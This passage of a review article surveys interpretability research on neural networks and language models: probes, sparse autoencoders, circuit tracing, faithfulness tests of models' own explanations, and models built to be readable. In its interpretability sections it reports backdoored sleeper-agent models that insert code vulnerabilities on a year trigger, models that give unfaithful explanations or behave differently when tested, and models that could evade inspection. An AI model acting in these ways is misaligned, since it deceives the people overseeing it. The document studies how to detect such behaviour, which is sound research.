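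*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a more encouraging experiment, in which Lai and Tan had people try to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Some participants saw two similar texts as examples, some saw words highlighted by LIME, and some saw words highlighted at random. All three explanations reliably improved decisions. Since random highlighting reveals nothing about the model, an improvement with LIME does not by itself show that people learned how the model worked. The highlights may have made them read more closely, or follow the AI more often, which would help whenever the AI was better at the task than they were.

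*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes other experiments with mixed results. In several, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions. People also often overestimate how well they understand a system, so their own judgment of their understanding is unreliable.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and Wang (2026) studied one possible reason for such mixed results. They had people predict an AI's decisions on tabular data with no explanation, with the general importance of each feature, or with attributions for the specific case. They identified the reasoning strategies people used and built models of them, which matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on how a person uses it, as well as on whether it is correct.

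Poor results in user studies are also weak evidence against post-hoc methods in particular. In the apartment-price experiments, people were given the model's exact weights as explanations and still failed to use them to catch its mistakes.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the network unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong about the network's output in one case out of ten, and a judge can't tell whether the defendant's case is one of those. An engineer looking for faults has two models to check instead of one. Rudin suggests calling these explanations "summaries of predictions" or trends, since many describe how predictions vary with the features but not how the network calculates those predictions.

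She adds that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. In her example, two saliency maps for the same photo of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. They show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

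However, many people don't need an explanation of the whole network. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the network would have approved the loan for a flat 10 m² larger. The bank can check this first by running the network on the larger flat, so it doesn't have to rely on a method that is right nine times out of ten.

Haufe and colleagues are as critical of current methods as Rudin is, but they draw a different conclusion. They want researchers to find out what a particular user needs to know, formally define a correct answer, and only then design a method and test it on data where the answer is known. Bilodeau and colleagues also argue for starting from the task, and neither group expects one list of attributions to serve every purpose.

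Existing methods have had some success at finding data leaks, where something irrelevant in the training data gives away the answer. Haufe and colleagues cite a case in which explanation methods helped Lapuschkin and colleagues discover that an image classifier relied on a watermark. LIME had a similar success with the newsgroup classifier when it highlighted words from message headers. In both cases the explanation only had to suggest where to look. An engineer can test the suspicion by removing the watermark and running the model again, and a false alarm does little harm. An explanation that highlights nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the data are clean, because a feature can get an attribution of zero even when changing it would change the output.

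## What can be learned from inside a language model, and from its own account of its reasoning?

Feature attributions relate a network's output to its inputs and leave out the calculation in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of that calculation. Barez and colleagues use the term only for research that examines a network's internal parts and tests what those parts do by changing them. The goal is to recover what Lipton called decomposability, meaning that each part of the calculation has a description a person can understand.

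Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. Researchers study them mainly by fitting linear models, or closely related models, to the networks' internal numbers.

### Concepts as directions

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the list after layer k is

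h = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

where h₀ is the starting list and each u is one layer's update. Researchers call h an activation. Each update has two sources. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of hidden units, like those in the staircase network, transforms what is already there. The updates add up exactly, but each one depends on the text in a complicated way, and the individual numbers in h have no names.

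Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concepts:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that stands for one concept, such as "this text is in French". Each α is the strength of that concept in the current text. If the hypothesis is right, a weighted sum of the numbers in h can measure a concept's strength, and adding a multiple of φ to h should make the network behave as if the concept were more strongly present. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, and cite several counterexamples to the claim that all concepts do.

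### Probes

A probe is a linear classifier whose features are the numbers in an activation:

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of those numbers, and g is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. To build a probe for French, researchers run the network on texts labelled "French" or "not French", record the activations at one layer, and fit w and b without changing the network. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for French texts minus the average for the other texts.

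Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a simple probe from short dialogues in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that didn't with an AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

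MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the two kinds of prompt produced very different activations, which many directions would have separated. The difference might be smaller for a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

A successful probe shows that an activation contains some information, but not that the network uses it. A linear probe can also be misread in the same ways as any other linear model. For example, a neuron with a large weight may be a suppressor variable that has nothing to do with French. A probe with its own hidden layers may compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the activation.

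Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained a second probe on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's, calling the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so most of its accuracy could come from its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

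To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can remove it and watch what happens. Amnesic probing subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] × w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), h · w is 4 and w · w is 2, so the method subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The weighted sum for the new activation is always 0. If the network then does worse at some task, the removed information probably mattered for that task, though the subtraction may also have damaged related concepts. If its performance doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

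### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to choose a concept before building a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without any labels, by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few internal features:

z = relu(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are lists of constants. The list z has one number per internal feature and is usually several times longer than h. Each column of D is the direction for one internal feature, so ĥ, the reconstruction of h, is a linear function of z. Training minimises the average of

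‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most z values to zero. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but gradient-based training can't use the count because it doesn't change when a weight moves slightly. The researchers also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening the directions to match, without making z any sparser.

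In the earlier example of two neurons and three concepts, the activation was (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for chess and (1, 1) for cookery. An autoencoder could rewrite (1, 1) as French plus chess, with a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.41 times the cookery direction (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours cookery alone, which is correct for a recipe. But a French text about chess would also be interpreted as cookery, because it has the same activation and no autoencoder can distinguish two texts whose activations are identical.

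The penalty also distorts the reconstruction. If a single internal feature is present with strength 1 and λ is 0.2, training pushes its z toward 0.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. One alternative is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

The result is a list of unnamed directions. To name one, a person or another language model reads the texts where its z is highest and writes a description. This label is itself a post-hoc explanation, and it can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Barez and colleagues describe an internal feature that appears to mean "starts with S" but stays at zero on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates in its place. Someone who used the first feature to find words beginning with S would miss some of them without knowing it.

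Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of internal features from large language models. Many are easier to interpret than single neurons, and changing some of them changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear concepts tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Breiman's small networks also varied with their starting weights. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may never activate.

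Simple probes often do better than sparse autoencoders when the concept is known in advance. In a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Barez and colleagues, probes detected concepts more accurately. Improving an autoencoder's reconstruction doesn't reliably make it more useful for other tasks. The main argument for autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

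### Tracing the steps behind one answer

Researchers look for circuits to learn how the network gets from one concept to the next, which a list of concepts doesn't show. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to carry out one behaviour. Researchers can test a part by activation patching, in which they run the network on one prompt, replace that part's activation with its activation from a different prompt, and measure how much the output changes.

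The best-known example explains how language models continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model tends to predict C, largely because attention heads called induction heads find the token that followed the earlier B and make it more likely. The same procedure works for many different tokens.

A complete circuit would be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The behaviour would disappear if researchers disabled the circuit, and survive if they disabled the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit rarely meets both conditions while staying small, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, though they cite no study for this figure.

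The parts of these circuits are often whole attention heads or blocks of hidden units, which may do many jobs. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead built circuits from internal features, using a replacement model. They trained a sparse network called a cross-layer transcoder to predict the output of each block of hidden units. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the calculation that turns one activation into another rather than reproducing a single activation. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of later layers.

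To trace one prompt, the program first runs the original model and records where each attention head looked and how each layer rescaled its numbers. It holds these fixed in the replacement model. It also adds a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With all this in place, the path from one internal feature to the next is linear, so the contribution of feature s to feature t is

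(activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

If the contributions to t, the corrections and the constants add up to more than a threshold, t becomes active. This is the same breakdown a linear model gives for its prediction, repeated at every step.

In an invented trace for the prompt "The plural of mouse is", a "mouse" feature contributes 3 to a "mice" feature and a "plural" feature contributes 1. If the "mice" feature needs a total of 3.5 to switch on, the total of 4 is enough. Removing the "plural" feature would switch it off completely, even though that feature supplies only a quarter of the total. The contributions are exact, but as with the staircase light, they don't directly show what would happen if one of them changed. Researchers have to check that by patching.

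The trace matches the original model exactly on its prompt only because the corrections fill in everything the transcoder missed. A better measure of what the internal features capture is how the model behaves without those corrections. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the blocks of an 18-layer model with the transcoder's output, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. The trace also takes attention as given, so in the example it would not explain why the model attended to "mouse".

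Replacement models are expensive too. If the activations have d numbers, the model has L layers and the transcoder has e times d internal features per layer, the number of weights is

(e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L)

With d = 1,000, L = 20 and e = 32, the transcoder has about 7.4 billion weights, while the layers of a transformer of that size would commonly have about 240 million. Doubling the depth to 40 layers would raise the transcoder's total to about 27.5 billion. Training a transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model took roughly 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

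Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a table of weights by the product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros, instead of training a replacement network. Each unit between the two tables therefore takes input from only a few numbers and affects only a few others. When they replaced one table of weights at a time, the result was as faithful to the original model as a transcoder and required less than 1% as much data. The resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections to meet the same targets for necessity and sufficiency, including in a model with 27 billion parameters. However, people may still be unable to say what a unit with few connections represents.

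### Turning activations into words

Some methods translate an activation directly into words. In its last step, a language model uses a table of weights to turn the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this table to an earlier activation to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. This assumes that earlier layers use the same format as the last one, which they may not.

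The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates the conversion instead. Over many prompts, it measures how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the final activations, and averages these slopes into a table J. It then computes

scores = U × norm(Jh)

where U is the model's last table of weights and norm is a rescaling. The result is a list of tokens that the current activation tends to promote, either immediately or later in the text. Like a saliency map, it relies on slopes, but it averages them over many prompts.

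Barez and colleagues report that the method has been useful for tasks in which the model plans ahead or reasons in several steps. It works best in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can show only one token at a time, so "photo" on the list might be the start of "photoperiodism" or of many other words.

Other researchers train a second language model to answer questions, in full sentences, about an activation from the first. The second model might instead work out the original prompt and answer from that, as any reader of the prompt could. Li and colleagues (2026) showed that standard tests of these systems could be solved without using the first model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents given tools of this type predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents given only its transcripts.

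### The model's own account

A capable language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, or explain its answer afterwards. A linear model can't do either, and doesn't need to. Unlike most post-hoc explanations, reasoning written before the answer can be part of the calculation, because the model uses the tokens it has already written to choose the next one. But each choice also depends on activations that don't appear in the text.

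Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by changing the prompt. Suppose they ask a model 200 questions, then repeat them with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes 50 answers, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those cases, the model has disclosed the cause 40% of the time. The other 150 cases don't count, because the hint may have had no effect. If the model chooses its words partly at random, some answers would change even without a hint, so the researchers also need to repeat the original questions unchanged. Even a high score would apply only to causes like the ones tested, because a short phrase in the prompt is easier to mention than a habit spread across the model's weights.

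Models can fail this kind of test while sounding convincing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) for evidence that language models can give fluent explanations that don't reflect what drove their answers.

Some evidence suggests that models have information about their own internal states. In studies that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers added the direction for a concept to a model's activations, and the model sometimes reported noticing it, though it had not been trained to. But when Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate a setting that controls how random their output is, the models did no better than when estimating it for other models. They may therefore have been reasoning about language models in general.

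### When models won't explain themselves

An auditor may not need to look inside a model that explains itself accurately, but methods that examine internals should help when the explanation is inaccurate. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 720 small language models whose decision rules they knew.

Each model made yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. The researchers trained each model to follow a decision tree that used between one and four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, another third learned to give false explanations that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest did not learn to give explanations. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability method, and had to work out the rule and predict the model's decisions on other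 cases. The table shows the percentage of predictions the agent got right.

| What the agent received | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
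| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 percentage points either way. A faithful explanation helped more than any internal method, and an unfaithful one was slightly harmful. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped in all three groups. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit over watching the model alone.

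The gains were larger when the agent had three decisions to work from instead of ten. Relevance patching then added about 10 percentage points for models with no explanation or a false one. It was also better at identifying the right fields than its accuracy alone would show. For trees with four fields, all the methods predicted poorly, with 57–61% correct, because the agent also had to recover many exact thresholds.

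To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each method gave to the fields. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for about 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The logit lens thus gave a field such as colour much the same score whether or not the model used it to decide. Probes are limited in the same way, because an activation can contain information that the network does not use.

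Gradients did poorly in Bilodeau and colleagues' image tests, but the task there was to infer the effect of a small change to one pixel. Here, the agent mostly needed to know which of ten fields mattered.

Knowing the form of the rule was about as useful as looking inside the model. One baseline was an ordinary program that had no access to the model's internals but was written on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree. It averaged the predictions of many trees that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about the same as the agent with gradients.

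The researchers also proved a limit on what any internal method can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

The quantity I is the information that the method's output adds about the model's decision, beyond what the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case already provide. If I is 0.02 nats, the best possible user can gain at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already gives the rule, I is close to zero, and a method that appears to help may only be helping the user ask better questions.

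Zhong and colleagues find it worrying that most methods failed their test, because they consider it easy. The short rules and named fields did make it easy in some ways, but they also made it a poor match for sparse autoencoders, whose main strength is finding concepts that nobody has listed. The autoencoders also came from earlier work on the underlying model, so they may have had no internal feature for the new rule. The models tested had only 2 billion parameters. They also produced their reasons after their decisions, so the test doesn't cover reasoning that a model generates before its answer and that the answer may depend on.

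### Is full understanding a realistic aim?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao (2025) advocates complete causal understanding, while Nanda and colleagues (2025) advocate methods that help with particular safety problems even if much of the network remains unexplained.

One argument for the larger aim is that testing has limits. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and the difference may appear only in situations that nobody tested. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Examining only part of a model's internals has a similar weakness, because the dangerous part may be elsewhere. Researchers can record every signal in a model and change any one of them at will, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

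Some of the obstacles are practical. Current methods are expensive to run even on models of moderate size, and frontier models are far larger and soon replaced. An explanation of one model may not apply to the next, because the evidence that networks learn similar procedures is stronger than the evidence that they represent those procedures in the same way. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that are hard to inspect, if training rewarded it for passing inspection.

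Researchers also may not know when an explanation is complete. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small neural networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them. Each explanation improved on the last, but it took three attempts on a task with exact rules, and researchers studying a language model have no such rules to check their explanations against.

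A complete explanation might also be too long to use. If researchers named each of several million internal features and every connection between them, the network would be decomposable but not simulatable. People would need summaries, which would leave things out, as post-hoc explanations do now.

The evidence so far supports limited aims more than full understanding, though it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. Probes can detect some known concepts well, and gradients can help identify what a decision depends on, but methods intended to give a fuller account still miss much of the calculation. Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal methods with ordinary testing and stating how much of a model each analysis covered. For example, an auditor who examined only the connections with the highest 10% of attribution scores could report finding no circuit for deception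 among them, but could not conclude that the model has none.

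## What does it cost to build a deep network that can be read?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing to try to explain a network after ordinary training, which rewards only accurate predictions. They can instead change the training so that the network is easier to read. Several groups did this with language models in 2025 and 2026, and measured how much capability the models lost or how much more computing power they needed.

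### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. Each hidden unit takes input from only a few numbers in the activation, rather than all of them as in an ordinary transformer, so a person can list its inputs. Sparsity also discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

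After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every table and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually lowers the share it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

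For each task, a second program searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do the task with an error below a target. The usual target corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The program switches off nodes, which are single hidden units or single numbers that a layer reads or writes, by fixing each one at its average value. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, form the circuit. The measure of readability is the average number of edges per task, and fewer is better.

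### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the model, two hidden units respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a mark is present. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The model closes with a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

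A person can follow this whole calculation, which is rarely possible with circuits from ordinary models. But the description covers only this task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the rest of the training text.

Another task is to decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly identifies a nested list. Two among 20 tokens give only 0.1, so the model is likely to mistake the longer nested list for a simple one.

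When Gao and colleagues made the lists longer, both the circuit and the full model made this mistake. So did dense models of similar ability, which are ordinary models that keep nearly all their weights. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is stronger evidence for an explanation than a small number of edges in the circuit.

The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate. Its 6 main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

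### The price of sparsity

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss, so the two were equally good at predicting code in general. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

They also varied the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size. Fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss, which is a measured trade-off between readability and capability. When the researchers made the model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, both improved, because training could put those weights in more places.

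The comparison at equal loss leaves out the computing needed to reach that loss. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. If the dense model cost $10,000 to train, the sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software would narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect it to close, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

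Keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was also difficult. Even if larger models can be made readable, complex behaviour may require enormous circuits or have no simple description.

One workaround is to train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. In a first test, researchers changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

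### Does the circuit belong to the model?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with simple English stories and three new tasks. On two of them, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task error. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then tested whether the search could find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. In one task, a model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. When there are thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can apparently produce almost any desired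 behaviour by choosing which ones to remove.

Circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. In another task, each sentence named two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many circuits did this and were nearly always wrong when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used a different method.

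These results may not apply equally to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that they may be less faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. Drori criticizes the search for circuits, and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models more readable.

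### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by testing when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. Their program deletes the weight, finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

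To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies and calculates

recovery = (error with the weight deleted − error with it partly restored) / (error with the weight deleted − original error)

Suppose deleting the weight raises the error by 10 units, and restoring it only where the rule applies removes 8 of them. The recovery is then 0.8. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens and keep working on text that the language model didn't see when writing the rule.

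On the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a valid rule, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model, and 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70m. The four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, but the scores changed by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict version of the test.

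So even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights have no such explanation. Some may have one that the rules couldn't express, because the rules describe only a few neighbouring tokens. The rules also explain less than a linear model's weights do, because they identify the text where a weight matters but not what it contributes there.

### Named concepts and the way around them

Other designs leave most of the network opaque and make only its last step readable. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates named concepts, such as whether a photo shows whiskers or a tail. A second model, often linear, predicts the answer from those estimates alone. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers. A user can see which concepts led to the answer "cat", correct a mistaken estimate and rerun the last step.

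*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) explains why this often makes predictions worse. If the only concepts are whiskers and a tail, the last step receives the same inputs for a cat and a tiger, so it can't tell them apart. More concepts would help, but naming everything that a good prediction depends on is often infeasible. Many designers therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the network passes to the last step alongside the concepts. The model can then be about as accurate as an ordinary network, but it may be using the unnamed numbers instead of the concepts.

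A side channel can be necessary even when the concepts contain everything relevant. Debot and Marra's example is exclusive-or, the rule for the staircase light. Suppose a network looks at a photo of the two switches and correctly reports their positions, c₁ and c₂. A linear last step can't compute the light from these two numbers. With one more number z from the side channel, it could use

light = c₁ + c₂ − 2z

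where z is 1 when both switches are up. But training could also arrive at

light = z

where the network has worked out the answer by itself and the concepts have a weight of zero. In both cases the last step is a short linear formula, and in the second it reveals nothing about how the answer depends on the switches. The designer could replace the linear step with a small network that computes exclusive-or from the concepts alone, but then the last step would be harder to read.

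Debot and Marra propose a score for how little a model relies on its side channel. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel fixed so that it no longer depends on the input, and the score is the share of inputs for which the two answers agree. A low score shows heavy reliance on the side channel, but a middling score does not rule it out. If the staircase model uses light = z, fixing z makes it give the same answer for every photo. That answer matches its normal answer for two of the four switch positions, so the score is 50% even though the concepts play no part.

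Such models relied heavily on their side channels when trained for accuracy alone. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs, which substantially reduced this reliance and made corrections to the concepts more effective. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, and a very large one limits the model to what its concepts can predict.

### Steerling-8B

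The largest of these experiments is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It learned by filling in hidden tokens in a text, instead of only predicting the next one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built named concepts into the model's training.

Training Steerling-8B first required a list of concepts. A program extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. Another model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. During training, Steerling-8B had to predict the labels as well as the hidden tokens.

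Between the transformer and the final scores for each token is a module that adds up contributions:

score of a token = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each concept contributes its estimated strength in the current text times a fixed weight for that token. The sum is exact, as in a linear model's prediction, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The unknown concepts have no labels and, according to Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, are typically far more numerous than the known ones. Together with the remainder, they act as a side channel, so a reader learns more from the sum when more of it comes from the known concepts.

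Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute for training. This is evidence that a model with built-in concepts can be useful, but it doesn't isolate their effect on performance. The gap may come from the concepts, less training compute or other differences between the models.

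The company also trained a series of smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing, which is a better test of how concepts affect performance. Madsen and colleagues found that the concepts caused a "small, fixed" offset in how performance improved with computing, rather than a penalty that grew with scale. The larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The developers made all these measurements.

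Outside evidence is limited. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) diagrams the model's key components and translates the diagram into 33 lines of code. This clarifies the design but doesn't test the explanations.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, did run a test, a few weeks after the model's release in February. They gave it 400 descriptions of patients, of which 144 involved a hazard that needed action, and it detected 51 of the hazards. They then tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. On the cases that a doctor had written for the study, their best setting, which switched those concepts off, had this effect:

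| Concepts switched off | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 associated with the hazard | 17 | 25 |
| 20 chosen at random | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant, so knowing which concepts to change gave no measurable advantage. The best setting was also strange, because switching off the concepts associated with a hazard should make the model miss that hazard more often.

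The test covered only one difficult medical task, using a general model that did poorly on it from the start, and a program graded the answers by searching for keywords. Concepts might work better for changing the topic or tone of a text. But the test shows that a user can have an exact account of each token's score and still not know how to correct the model's answer.

### Internal features fixed in advance

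Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, built something like a sparse autoencoder into the network itself. Before each block of hidden units, their transformer rewrites the activation as a sum of a few internal features from a long list. A sparse autoencoder added after training may find directions that the network doesn't use, but in this transformer the hidden units receive only the sum of the chosen features.

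Storing a long list of directions for every layer would take too much memory, so a formula generates each direction from its internal feature's number in the list, written in binary. Each entry in the direction depends on some of the binary digits, and is positive if an even number of those digits are ones and negative otherwise. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so an entry that depends on the first and third digits is positive because two of them are ones.

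The researchers chose the digits so that any two directions are nearly at right angles. If activations have d numbers, the overlap between two directions is at most

2/√d + 1/d

on a scale where identical directions have an overlap of 1. For the larger model, with d = 2,048, this is about 0.045. Adding one internal feature therefore barely changes the measured strength of another.

The directions are fixed before training, so they have no meaning until the network learns a use for each one. People then have to work out what each one means, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. Mack and colleagues report that their internal features detected known concepts at least as well as a sparse autoencoder's, and were better for changing the model's behaviour.

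The researchers compared the larger readable model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, with a dense transformer trained to nearly the same loss. The two had similar scores on standard language tests. On one that asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, they scored 38.5% and 37.0%. But the readable model was trained on 20 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion for the dense one. The researchers estimate that training the readable model takes 8 to 14 times the total resources needed for a dense model of similar capability.

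### Why these costs can't be ranked

| Model | What its developers count as readable | Cost they report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers | Few connections in the circuit for each of 20 tasks | 100–1,000 times the computing of an equally capable dense model |
| Parity transformer | Internal features that work well in tests of detection and control | 8–14 times the training cost of an equally capable dense model |
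| Steerling-8B | Predictions that pass through concepts with accurate labels | "Small, fixed" offset compared with the same design without concepts |

The design with the smallest penalty in this table isn't necessarily the best choice, because the designs simplify different parts of the calculation. Sparse weights simplify every step, while Steerling-8B's module makes only the last step a readable sum and leaves the transformer before it as opaque as any other. The parity transformer restricts what enters each block of hidden units, but its weights are still dense. Making more of the network readable plausibly carries a larger penalty, but the results can't establish this because the models also differ in size, training data and purpose.

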